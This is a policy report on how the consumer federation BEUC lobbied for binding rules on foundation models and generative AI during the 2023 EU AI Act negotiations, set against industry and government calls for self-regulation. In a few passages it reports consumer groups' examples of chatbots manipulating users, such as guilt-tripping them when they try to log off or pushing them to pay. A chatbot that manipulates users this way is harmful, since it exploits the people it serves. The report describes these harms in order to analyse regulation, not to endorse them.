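# BEUC's lobbying on foundation models and general-purpose AI in the 2023 AI Act negotiations

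## BEUC and the dispute over foundation models in the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the member states, jointly make EU law. They reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023. The Act regulates AI according to risk, banning a few practices, placing heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring, and leaving most other AI with light duties or none.

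The 2021 proposal had left out the models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and these were the hardest point in the last six months of talks. The Parliament called them foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Consumer groups more often spoke of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video and usually runs on a foundation model. BEUC, a Brussels federation of consumer organisations, wanted binding duties for every provider of generative AI, while the French, German and Italian governments wanted the makers of foundation models to regulate themselves.

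### BEUC

BEUC is the acronym of the group's French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. Its English name is "The European Consumer Organisation". Consumer groups from six countries founded it in 1962. According to BEUC's *Who we are*, it now has 42 member organisations in 31 countries and a staff of more than 50. It had slightly more members during the AI Act talks. *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others* (Foo, 2023), a Reuters report from April 2023, gives the figure as 46 members in 32 countries. Some members are from outside the EU, including Norway's Forbrukerrådet, which did much of the groundwork on generative AI.

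BEUC refuses money from companies and from bodies with strong company ties, under the rules in its *How we are funded*, and it publishes a list of its funders each year. The European Commission's *European and international consumer organisations* lists four EU-level consumer federations, of which only BEUC and ANEC, a group that works on technical standards, receive a Commission subsidy. BEUC therefore gets part of its income from an institution it lobbies. The subsidy did not noticeably soften BEUC's position on AI. In May 2023 its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, called the Commission's proposal "disappointing".

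Pachl was BEUC's public voice on AI throughout 2023, speaking for it in press releases and signing letters to the authorities. Technology companies used these ordinary lobbying tools too, with the opposite aim. In June 2023 Pachl urged the EU institutions to resist what she called the "powerful lobbying of Big Tech companies" to weaken the law.

### How a trilogue works

Neither BEUC nor the companies had a seat in the trilogues, the closed meetings in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of an EU law. Before trilogues start, the Parliament and the Council each adopt a position as their negotiators' mandate. The Parliament sends its rapporteurs, the members in charge of the file, who on the AI Act were Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache. Spain spoke for the governments in the second half of 2023 because it held the Council's rotating presidency. The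 Commission takes part as the proposal's author and often drafts compromises.

Officials do most of the work between the political meetings. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors on 24 November, illustrates this. Officials worked through a table that set the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's mandate and the Council's mandate side by side, with a fourth column for the draft agreement. The table marked in green the rows that needed only confirmation and in red those that went to the politicians. In the month after the fourth trilogue, officials held six technical meetings with the Parliament to reduce the number of open points, but twelve topics, including foundation models, still remained for the fifth.

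To go beyond the Council's mandate, the presidency must ask the ambassadors, who meet as the Committee of Permanent Representatives, for a revised one. Spain, which held the presidency, had done so in July, September and October, and planned to do so again on 29 November and 1 December. Working parties of national officials meet at the level below the ambassadors. Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* announced one such meeting, which the governments called to break their deadlock over foundation models.

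This procedure gives the governments of large countries a second chance to object after the Council has fixed its position. The Council decides on such laws by qualified majority, and four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a text. France, Germany and Italy together easily exceeded that share but needed a fourth country.

Outsiders see little of this. The November note is marked "LIMITE", which restricts its circulation, so a group such as BEUC has to work from leaks and its contacts with negotiators. A trilogue deal is also provisional until both institutions have voted on it. The European Parliament (2024) voted on the AI Act on 13 March 2024, adopting a position that replaced its amendments of June 2023.

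### Why the 2021 proposal fitted these models badly

The Commission built its proposal around the "intended purpose" of an AI system, meaning the use its provider intends for it. That purpose determines whether a system is high-risk and what many of the duties require. In the Commission's wording, reproduced alongside the Parliament's amendments on EUR-Lex, high-risk systems must have a level of accuracy that is appropriate "in the light of their intended purpose". Their logs must allow a degree of traceability suited to that purpose, and their instructions must describe the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse.

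A company that sells a credit-scoring tool can work with such rules because it knows what the tool is for. The developer of a model that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions has no single purpose against which to measure accuracy, and may not know everything the model can do. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the proposal "a poor fit for foundation models" and pointed to capabilities beyond those developers first envisioned.

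Another problem was how the 2021 proposal assigned responsibility. If a software firm built a credit-scoring tool on another company's model, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to account for its data and testing. The model's developer would have no obligations under the proposal, even though it had chosen the training data and run the early tests.

The law firm Taylor Wessing traced how the Council took up general-purpose AI, beginning with the first calls for rules in August 2021. Slovenia, which then held the presidency, responded with a draft Article 52a that kept general-purpose AI outside the Act unless someone marketed or used it for a purpose the Act covered. France reversed this in the first half of 2022 with a draft that put some duties on general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French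 EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that the draft's definition also included open-source software. The Czech presidency went further, proposing all the high-risk requirements for these general-purpose systems.

### The Council's Article 4b

The Council unanimously adopted its mandate on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Article 4b of the mandate covered general-purpose AI systems that may be used as high-risk systems or as parts of them. A "system" here is a product, such as a chatbot or a speech-recognition program, as distinct from the model it runs on.

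The Council did not apply the high-risk rules to these systems directly. An implementing act would specify how the rules should apply, after a detailed impact assessment, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022). An implementing act is a secondary measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of the member states. Article 4b thus settled who would have duties, but providers could not yet tell from the Council's text much of what those duties would require.

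### The Parliament's Article 28b

ChatGPT had been available for half a year when the Parliament took its position. The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees agreed a text on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) noted that it was adopted without further changes. Drake, Peets and Topol (2023), lawyers at Covington, thought the new duties for foundation models were perhaps the most significant departure from the earlier drafts.

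Those duties stood in Article 28b, in the law itself. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* and CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023), two law firms' guides, went through them. The provider of a foundation model would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain;
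- use only datasets that are subject to proper data governance, including checks for bias;
- design the model for adequate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (the ability to correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and test it extensively;
- apply standards that lower its energy use;
- write technical documentation and instructions that allow companies building on the model to meet their own obligations;
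- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database;
- keep the technical documentation for ten years.

The European Parliament's official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists extra duties for providers of generative AI: disclosing that AI generated the content, building in safeguards against illegal content, and publishing detailed summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

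These obligations applied regardless of the model's eventual use or how the provider distributed it, whether alone, inside a product, through a paid online interface or as open source. But Article 28b did not classify foundation models as high-risk systems by default, and the Act's heaviest requirements still depended on use.

The Spanish presidency later played down the difference between the two mandates. In a second note under the same title, dated 28 November 2023, the Council of the EU (2023) described them as aimed at different parts of the value chain but motivated by "the same concerns and objectives". That is fair for the credit-scoring example, since both articles would have made someone upstream of the software firm share the burden. The mandates differ more for a chatbot that people use at home for advice or company, the sort of product that worried consumer groups. If the provider's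 system had no high-risk use, Article 4b would not apply, and little would remain beyond the Act's separate rule that people should know they are dealing with a machine. Article 28b would still have required the model's provider to look for risks and reduce them before release.

By late November the compromise drafts had replaced the Parliament's term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models". They kept "general-purpose AI systems" for the products built on those models.

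### BEUC's calls for investigations in spring 2023

BEUC first treated ChatGPT as a matter for the authorities that enforce existing law. On 30 March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US civil society group, filed a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-4 with the US Federal Trade Commission. BEUC followed the same day with a press release, *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), asking EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Meyer's *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (2023) described the two moves as a coordinated pushback. Pachl argued for BEUC that the AI Act would take years to apply and that waiting for it was "not good enough" while people were already using the technology.

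In April BEUC put the request in writing, with one letter to the network of national consumer protection authorities and the Commission and another to the network of product safety authorities. As Foo reported, BEUC warned that chatbots produce text that looks reliable but is often wrong, which can mislead consumers and lead to deceptive advertising. It also warned that children are more exposed than adults. BEUC asked the consumer protection authorities to find out where such systems were on sale and what remedies they could use. It asked the safety authorities to exchange information and open their own investigation. BEUC published its *Call for action to open an inquiry on generative AI systems* (2023) on 24 April.

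BEUC responded to the committee vote in May with *MEPs push for improvement in AI legislation to protect consumers* (2023). In it, Pachl welcomed the Parliament's wish to regulate large language models, the text-producing kind of foundation model, but doubted whether the rules would be enough. Her larger complaints were that companies could escape the high-risk rules by declaring their own services not high-risk, and that the general principles for trustworthy AI, which were meant for all AI, were voluntary.

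The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) made the case at greater length on 20 June in *Ghost in the machine* (2023), a report on the harms of generative AI to consumers. BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) summarised its examples. A chatbot may give wrong medical advice, or use emotional language to make users feel guilty or push them into paying for something. Image generators sexualise women, especially women of colour. Fraudsters can produce convincing text in bulk. Some developers have closed their systems to outside scrutiny, so nobody else can check how they collected their data.

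In *New report* (2023), which announced the publication, the Norwegian Consumer Council's digital policy director, Finn Myrstad, argued that existing laws could deal with many of these problems if authorities had the staff and skill to enforce them, and that new rules should cover the rest.

Consumer groups in 13 countries used the occasion to urge their national authorities to investigate. AP reported that the letters went to consumer, data protection, competition and product safety authorities. BEUC's release gives the number of countries as 14 but names participating groups from only 13. The 14th is probably France, where UFC-Que Choisir supported the action with an article. Agence Europe's *Consumer associations in 13 EU countries call on their authorities* placed all 13 in the EU, although Iceland, North Macedonia and Norway are not members.

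The trilogue had opened six days before.

### Timeline, June to December 2023

The dates of the first four trilogues come from the presidency's note of 24 November, and those of most of the November events come from Taylor Wessing. Under the "tiered approach" in the table, more duties apply to the most capable or most widely used models than to the rest.

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June | The Parliament adopts its mandate; the first trilogue takes place the same day |
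| 20 June | Forbrukerrådet publishes its report; consumer groups in 13 countries call for investigations |
| 18 July | Second trilogue |
| 2–3 October | Third trilogue, in Strasbourg |
| 24 October | Fourth trilogue, in Brussels; negotiators discuss a tiered approach to foundation models |
| 5 November | The Spanish presidency presents a draft of the tiered approach |
| 9 November | Germany, France and Italy lead opposition to binding rules for foundation models in a Council working party |
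| Mid-November | The three governments set out their plan for self-regulation in a non-paper, an informal position document |
| 19 November | The Commission presents a compromise text on general-purpose AI models |
| 21 November | Negotiators from the three institutions discuss the Commission's text |
| 28 November | The Spanish presidency sends a compromise proposal to the member states' ambassadors |
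| 6 December | The fifth trilogue begins |
| 9 December | The institutions announce a political agreement on the AI Act |

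## What BEUC asked for: binding rules for all generative AI

BEUC set out its demands for the trilogue in three documents. The most detailed is *AI and Generative AI* (2023), a position paper of 25 July. BEUC then sent policymakers a two-page letter on 2 October, the day the third trilogue began, and issued a press release on 23 October, the day before the fourth. In the paper and the letter, BEUC asked the negotiators to follow the Parliament's position on generative AI.

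BEUC's request had three parts: duties should apply outside high-risk uses, bind small companies as well as large ones, and be written into the law itself. A negotiator could accept one part and reject the others, and BEUC gave a different reason for each.

### Duties outside high-risk uses

In its letter of 2 October, BEUC warned that if the rules covered only high-risk uses, ChatGPT and similar chatbots such as Replika "would hardly be regulated". The Replika app offers a chatbot as a friend or partner. Everyday use of these chatbots falls outside the Act's high-risk list, yet it can expose people to manipulation, false information and breaches of privacy.

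*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) points out that general product safety rules would still apply "as a safety net" to AI outside the high-risk category. But those rules contain nothing specific on how a developer should choose training data or test a language model.

Google's October 2023 lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, took the opposite view. It argued that safety and the effect on fundamental rights depend on the specific use, so the Act should regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* answered that some risks arise while a company develops the model, and that a small firm using it may be unable to fix them. Mozilla's point is strong for flaws such as biased training data, though Google's is stronger for harms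 that depend on how a company presents a chatbot to its users.

The letter also raised Pachl's complaint from May that companies could declare their own services not high-risk. In an open letter, BEUC and more than 100 other civil society organisations had opposed the filter in Article 6 that would have allowed this. With the filter, a law limited to high-risk uses would have covered even fewer products.

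### The same duties for small companies

In the letter, BEUC asked for rules that bind all companies, "not only" Big Tech or gatekeepers (the EU Digital Markets Act's term for the largest platforms). Its main reason was that consumers suffer the same harm whether a small or a large company causes it. It added that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently, and that small companies may become big ones.

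The argument about harm is more persuasive than the example of OpenAI. A size threshold can cover a company once it has grown, as long as the authorities check often enough, but it doesn't protect the people who used the product before then.

### Duties in the law

In October, BEUC gave less argument for binding rules than for its other demands, and supported them mainly by endorsing the Parliament's text. Its reason, given in the 23 October press release *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023), was that consumers will not be able to trust the digital market if laws "leave key decisions to the big market players". Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council had been blunter in June, saying that history showed Big Tech could not be trusted to fix the problems on its own.

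Google wanted voluntary codes to settle how to assess and reduce risks, and even which models to cover. It argued that any capability test written into the law would already be out of date. BEUC's letter and press release did not address that argument, although it was the best one against detailed statutory rules. The usual answer is to put the duty in the law and leave the technical method to standards, which regulators can revise.

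BEUC's German member, the consumer federation vzbv, took the same side in July. Its *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023) supported the Parliament's due diligence obligations for providers of the foundation models used in generative AI.

### What the position paper asked of providers and deployers

The July paper went further than the Parliament in some respects. Mangin, in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*, summarised its demands on generative AI for Agence Europe:

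- whoever deploys a system should monitor how it affects consumers throughout its life, and deal with the effects;
- the documentation of risk assessments should be public, with a short and less technical version that tells consumers which risks may remain;
- where an assessment finds a risk, the system should go on the market only if the risk can be mitigated.

The last of these fell on providers, since they place systems on the market. It was stricter than Article 28b, which let a provider release a model with risks it had been unable to mitigate if it documented them. BEUC did accept that some risk would remain after mitigation, since consumers were to be told about it in the plain version.

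The demand on deployers addressed a different gap. Article 28b dealt mostly with what a model's developer does, but many effects on consumers appear only after a company has built a product and people have used it for months.

### Consumer rights as a means of enforcement

Duties on paper help consumers little if nobody enforces them. In BEUC (2023), a memorandum of priorities for the Spanish presidency, the organisation had already asked for effective remedies against harm from AI, including collective redress. The October letter listed five rights from the Parliament's text. Three of them did not depend on the system being high-risk:

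- a right to complain to a national supervisory authority;
- a right to go to court against that authority, for instance if it fails to act;
- collective redress, which would let consumers seek compensation together and let consumer organisations ask a court to stop an infringement.

The other two rights applied only to high-risk systems. People would have a right to know when such a system was in use and to get an explanation when its decision had legal effects for them. A ChatGPT user could therefore have complained or joined a collective action, but could not have demanded an explanation under these provisions.

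Collective redress also depended on BEUC's main demand, because a consumer organisation can sue over an infringement of the Act only if a company has broken a duty the Act imposes. If the Act imposed almost no duties on chatbot providers, consumer organisations could bring almost no cases against them under it.

By mid-October the Parliament and the Council had agreed on the right to complain. The member states thought an explicit right to a judicial remedy was unnecessary because national law already provided one.

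### The Spanish presidency's three tiers

The idea of tiers came from the Commission. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023), which relied on press reports from the third trilogue, described an oral proposal under which foundation models would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and some would face further obligations such as outside audits.

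The Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU expanded this to three tiers in a note to the member states' ambassadors on 17 October. The note presented the tiers as possible "landing zones" and did not yet include draft articles. The proposal relied heavily on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or product to find its weaknesses.

| Tier | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Document the model, its training and internal red-teaming; evaluate it against standard benchmarks; inform companies that build on it and let them test it |
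| Very capable foundation models | Models above a threshold of training compute, with no figure given | The duties above, plus external red-teaming by vetted testers, a system for assessing and reducing risks, and checks by independent auditors or researchers |
| General-purpose AI systems at scale | Products with [10 000] registered business users or [45 million] registered end users | External red-teaming by vetted testers; a system for assessing and reducing risks |

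The user numbers in square brackets were provisional. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The presidency used it as a stand-in for capability because there was no reliable way to measure capability directly. The presidency suggested a threshold matching the best models expected in 2024 or 2025, so models already on the market might have fallen below it.

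A provider could try to show that a model above the compute threshold was not "very capable", and a new EU body, the AI Office, could in exceptional cases place a model that fell below the threshold in that tier. A provider of a widely used product could ask for an exemption. The presidency also raised the possibility of extending the duties to smaller products if they posed risks that the model's developer could not adequately address.

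Some duties would apply regardless of tier. Every provider of a general-purpose AI system would have to state whether customers could use it for high-risk purposes. If the provider ruled out such uses, it would have to detect and prevent them. If it allowed them, the system would have to meet the high-risk requirements. AI-generated output would have to be detectable as such. All developers of foundation models would have to respect copyright holders who opted out of training and publish a summary of the training content.

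### BEUC's two objections

BEUC responded to leaked documents the day before the fourth trilogue. It called the method for classifying systems "unclear and complex" and predicted high uncertainty for regulators, consumers and companies.

That was a fair description of the note, because the compute threshold had no figure, the presidency listed training data and the number of high-risk applications as further possible criteria, and the Commission would have had to settle later how to count users. Companies disliked the classification too. Google could not see what separated an ordinary foundation model from general-purpose AI, and wanted the tier for widely used systems dropped. Mangin reported in *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations* that some fifteen start-up associations had asked the negotiators, also on 23 October, to clear up the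 ambiguities. But Google wanted rules for high-risk uses only, whereas BEUC wanted them for every system.

BEUC also objected that only systems from very large companies might be properly regulated, leaving many others with "only weak transparency requirements". The criteria were compute and users rather than company size, but training the largest models is expensive, so BEUC was probably right in practice about who would be covered. It also had a point about transparency, because most of the information required in the lowest tier would go to authorities and to companies building on the model. Consumers would get a summary of the training content and a means of detecting AI output, but they couldn't use either to judge whether a chatbot was safe to rely on.

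Other civil society groups had similar doubts. AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), written about the presidency's revised version in November, argued that a model's size does not reliably show whether it is safe, and that an ill-intentioned user can do a lot of harm with an average model. AlgorithmWatch accepted that duties could vary with impact, but wanted criteria that measured the effect on society.

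### A companion chatbot under four rules

Suppose a firm with 20 employees sells a companion chatbot to 200,000 people in the EU and rules out high-risk uses. It may have built the chatbot on a large supplier's model or trained its own model, one broad enough to count as a foundation model.

Under every approach to generative AI, the firm must tell users they are talking to a machine and obey the Act's ban on the most harmful manipulative techniques. The table shows what each approach would add, assuming the chatbot counts as a general-purpose AI system.

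| Rule | With a large supplier's model | With the firm's own model |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Large companies only | Nothing for the firm; the supplier has duties for its model | Nothing |
| October tiers | The firm states that it excludes high-risk uses, prevents them, and makes output detectable; the supplier has the duties for its model's tier | The firm has these duties and those for all foundation models |
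| Article 28b | The firm has the extra duties for generative AI; the supplier has the full set | The firm has the full set |

The extra duties under Article 28b, on disclosure, illegal content and copyright, also applied to companies that had not trained a foundation model themselves but had specialised someone else's into a generative AI product.

Suppose the chatbot makes users feel guilty when they try to log off, a harm the Norwegian Consumer Council had described in June. If the firm trained its own model, Article 28b would require it to look for such foreseeable risks and reduce them before release. None of the other three approaches would require this. The tiered approach would require the firm to document and evaluate its model, but only firms with higher-tier models would have to reduce risks.

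Even Article 28b would leave a gap if the firm used a supplier's model. The supplier would have to reduce the model's foreseeable risks, but the guilt-inducing behaviour might come from the personality the firm gave its chatbot. The chatbot's messages might also be legal, so the duty on illegal content might not help. BEUC's July demand that deployers monitor and address the effects on consumers would apply directly. The presidency's possible extension to smaller products might also work, but someone would first have to show that the chatbot posed such risks.

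The example supports BEUC's claim that rules based on high-risk use or company size would not cover products like this one. It also shows that adopting the Parliament's text unchanged would not have given BEUC everything it wanted.

### The cost to start-ups

The European AI Forum, an industry association, opposed the presidency's plan on 24 October in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), issued jointly with Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, and two smaller AI companies, Lengoo and Nyonic. They argued that the additional requirements would significantly increase operating costs and delay companies' entry into the market, but gave no estimate of either effect.

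The signatories did not oppose tiers in principle. Like Google, they rejected compute as a measure of risk, and they said companies could easily get around a compute threshold. They also complained that the presidency had not explained how developers should carry out the documentation and testing, or how it would protect trade secrets.

Their own proposal divided models by openness. All developers would have to document their models and red-team them internally. Developers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Developers of closed models would also face external red-teaming, risk mitigation and independent audits.

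This proposal contained no exemption for small companies, so a start-up with a closed model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. The industry's plan was therefore closer to BEUC's position on company size than the industry's complaint about costs suggests. The problem for consumers was the plan's lighter treatment of published models. Publishing a model helps researchers find its faults but does not oblige anyone to correct them. The exception for trade secrets might also have let a company claim the lighter treatment while withholding important information.

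BEUC had already answered the argument about start-ups in its letter, where it argued that harm does not depend on the size of the company. Google's paper partly supports this, because Google argued that malicious users will seek out a tool that suits them however few people use it. But Google also conceded that known risks may be more likely to cause harm as use widens. That is a reason to require more of widely used products, but it does not justify requiring almost nothing of the rest.

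BEUC's reply leaves the cost to small firms unresolved. The same audit takes a larger share of a small firm's budget, and a firm that cannot afford it may leave the market to the large companies BEUC distrusted. The burden would fall mainly on small firms that train their own foundation models, such as those that signed the statement. Start-ups that build on other companies' models could benefit from strict duties on their suppliers, as Mozilla argued. A workable compromise could have kept the duties for all providers but scaled the paperwork and testing to the risk and the provider's means.

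The fourth trilogue left the rules for foundation models open, but the Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules for all foundation models in favour of tiered rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). BEUC had asked negotiators to follow the Parliament, but the Parliament was now prepared to accept less than BEUC wanted.

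## The French, German and Italian plan for self-regulation and BEUC's case against it

After the fourth trilogue, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules for foundation models. The Spanish presidency's draft of 5 November kept documentation duties for all foundation models. It also kept risk assessments and audits for the most powerful models, which providers would have had to register in a public EU database. According to Taylor Wessing, the negotiators still disagreed over who should decide which models were the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted them in the Act itself.

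Within a week, they were arguing over whether the Act should contain any rules for foundation models.

### The breakdown of 9 and 10 November

At the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, officials from several member states, led by Germany, France and Italy, spoke against any such rules. The Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Taylor Wessing places both events at the working party, but the Parliament has no seat there, so the meeting its negotiators ended was probably a technical one between the institutions on 10 November. Euractiv reported on 10 November that the whole Act was at risk, and its later article *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) refers back to that report.

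Taylor Wessing attributes the change of course to pressure from national AI companies, above all Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral. Both feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors just as they were catching up. Aleph Alpha had recently secured $500 million in funding commitments.

This account of the companies' influence is plausible but second-hand. The counterproposal that Aleph Alpha signed on 24 October included outside red-teaming and independent audits for closed models. The three governments later asked for neither, so their plan was more lenient than the one Aleph Alpha had publicly supported.

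### What the non-paper proposed

France, Germany and Italy circulated their plan on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, they argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself", so the Act should regulate general-purpose AI systems and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They opposed a two-tier approach and what they called "un-tested norms" for models.

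| Element | What the governments proposed | How binding it was |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Commitments that could follow the G7's principles for AI developers and Article 69 of the draft Act | Called mandatory, with no legal basis named |
| Model card | A description of each foundation model, which its developer must make available | Mandatory; the only element the governments singled out as such |
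| Contents of the card | The information needed to understand how the model works, its capabilities and its limits | Required in general terms; developers' own best practices would supply the detail |
| Governance body | Help with guidelines and checks on model cards | Optional: the body "could" do both |
| Reporting | An easy way for companies to report a developer's breach; the authority should publish suspected violations | Nobody would have to report |
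| Sanctions at first | None | – |
| Sanctions later | A penalty system after an observation period of unstated length | Optional, and only under several conditions |

The governments took their examples of what a card might contain from current industry practice. They listed the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, the limitations, the results of bias studies and red-teaming for security.

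The EU could set up a penalty system later, but only after developers had repeatedly breached the code's transparency requirements, others had observed and reported the breaches, and the developers had left them uncorrected. An analysis and an impact assessment would then have to come before any penalty system. Breaches of the code's security commitments would not count. Unless the Act already gave the Commission the power to add penalties, the EU would also need new legislation, and the Act itself had by then been under negotiation for two and a half years.

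The governments cited two templates for their code, both voluntary. Article 69 encouraged companies to apply the high-risk requirements to other AI systems. The G7 had agreed its code of conduct in October through its Hiroshima process, and the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) described that code as a complement to the "legally binding rules" of the AI Act. The three governments wanted a similar code instead of binding rules for models.

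The plan was closer to BEUC's position than the tiers were on one point, because it treated small and large developers alike. But it did so by requiring very little of either.

### Does the risk lie in the application?

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the governments' premise on the practical ground that a model's provider cannot foresee or fully prevent every effect of the applications other companies build on it. This is true, and it would be a decisive objection to a law that held the provider responsible for all those effects. But the Parliament's Article 28b covered only foreseeable risks and let providers document the ones they could not remove.

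Another argument was that EU law regulates other products only in the form in which they reach users. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, disputed this in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), noting that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. A model that other firms pay to use is already a product, and its faults may pass into everything those firms build with it.

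BEUC had already challenged this premise in October, warning that rules confined to high-risk uses would barely affect ChatGPT or Replika. The governments did want to regulate general-purpose systems, which include ChatGPT. But they did not say what requirements such a system would have to meet when people used it for everyday advice or company, and without any, BEUC's objection still holds.

### BEUC's record on voluntary rules

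BEUC does not appear to have responded publicly to the non-paper in a letter, press release or press quote between 18 November and 8 December 2023, but other groups did. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) called a failure to impose mandatory rules on these models "a gross mistake". Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments to stop delaying the negotiations. BEUC's case against self-regulation therefore has to come from what it published before and after those weeks.

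The earliest evidence is from February 2023, when BEUC and the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a forum of European and American consumer groups, commented on joint EU-US plans for AI in *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023). They noted that the EU and US struck a different balance "between regulatory and voluntary measures" and warned that aligning the two approaches could reduce consumer protection on both sides of the Atlantic.

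That spring, two European commissioners promoted voluntary commitments for the period before the Act applied. On 31 May Margrethe Vestager announced an EU-US code of conduct with non-binding standards on matters such as risk audits and transparency, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023). Thierry Breton was asking companies to join an "AI Pact", which the digital policy newsletter Digital Watch described as a head start on rules that would become binding in two or three years.

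BEUC objected within days, and it lists a letter of 5 June 2023 entitled "EU-US AI voluntary code of conduct and an 'AI Pact' for Europe". IAPP's *Japan's PIPC warns ChatGPT about data collection, and other AI updates*, a news summary from an association of privacy professionals, reported that BEUC called the initiatives "highly problematic" while the EU was still finalising the Act. The summary does not give BEUC's reasons. But BEUC is unlikely to have accepted the November plan, which would have replaced binding rules for foundation models, whereas both earlier initiatives were meant to precede them.

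BEUC stated its reasons more clearly in the autumn. BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), the September open letter against the high-risk filter, objected that a company subject to the law could decide whether the law applied to it. The letter did not concern foundation models, but the non-paper had a similar weakness, because developers' own practices would have determined what a model card contained. In October, BEUC warned against leaving key decisions to big companies, and Pachl added that if the EU regulated generative AI badly, "it will be the big companies that will shape our societies", rather than democratic institutions.

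The December deal put duties for these models into the law, but BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023) still complained of an "over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate".

BEUC's objection was thus mainly about power, and less about the details of any particular code. This made its position consistent, but BEUC did not explain in these texts why a well-designed code with outside checks would fail. Some of the plan's supporters had serious arguments for such a code.

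### The industry case for the plan

On 23 November, DigitalEurope, a Brussels federation of technology companies and their national associations, published *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a statement with 33 signatories. It supported member states' moves to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. Only 8% of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75%, and barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) came from the EU. The signatories feared that regulation would drive new European developers away or stop them before they could grow.

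These figures show that Europe was behind, but the Act was not yet in force and cannot have been the cause. The statement also said that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market under the Act. This estimate came from a study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. The 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models, so the estimate covers the cost to a company selling a product, which the self-regulation plan would not have lowered.

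The plan might have raised that burden, as the German AI Association (2023) recognised. The association represents more than 400 small AI companies, some of which develop models, though many more build on other companies' models. In its statement of 30 November, it agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on high-risk applications and rejected tiers based on computing power. But it warned that without sufficient documentation from model developers, the firms using their models would face expensive compliance work and "a liability risk that they cannot adequately manage".

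The association expected this to hurt European model developers too. Customers would hesitate to use a poorly documented model, or would choose a supplier that promised to cover their legal costs, which the largest companies can best afford to do. The association therefore asked for clearly specified minimum requirements for a clearly specified set of model developers, rather than a code whose details developers would settle among themselves.

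Industry was not united behind pure self-regulation either. On 27 November 2023, six technology and industry associations, including the software group BSA, issued the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*. They criticised the proposed rules for models as unclear and inconsistent with a risk-based law, but asked for "co-regulation", in which public authorities and companies share the task of regulation.

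### What model cards could achieve without penalties

A good model card helps the firms that build on a model. If a developer reports on the card that it tested for bias only in English, a company planning a German recruitment tool knows it has more testing to do. Cards in a common format also let customers compare suppliers and give researchers specific claims to check.

A card is less useful for showing that a model is safe. The number of parameters indicates the model's size, which, as Bitkom itself argued, does not measure risk. Bias studies and red-teaming are more informative, but their value depends on which tests the developer chose and whether it reported the bad results. Current practice gave little reason to trust developers with these choices, since the Norwegian Consumer Council had complained in June that some were closing their systems to outside scrutiny. The non-paper also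 did not require developers to fix faults that a card disclosed.

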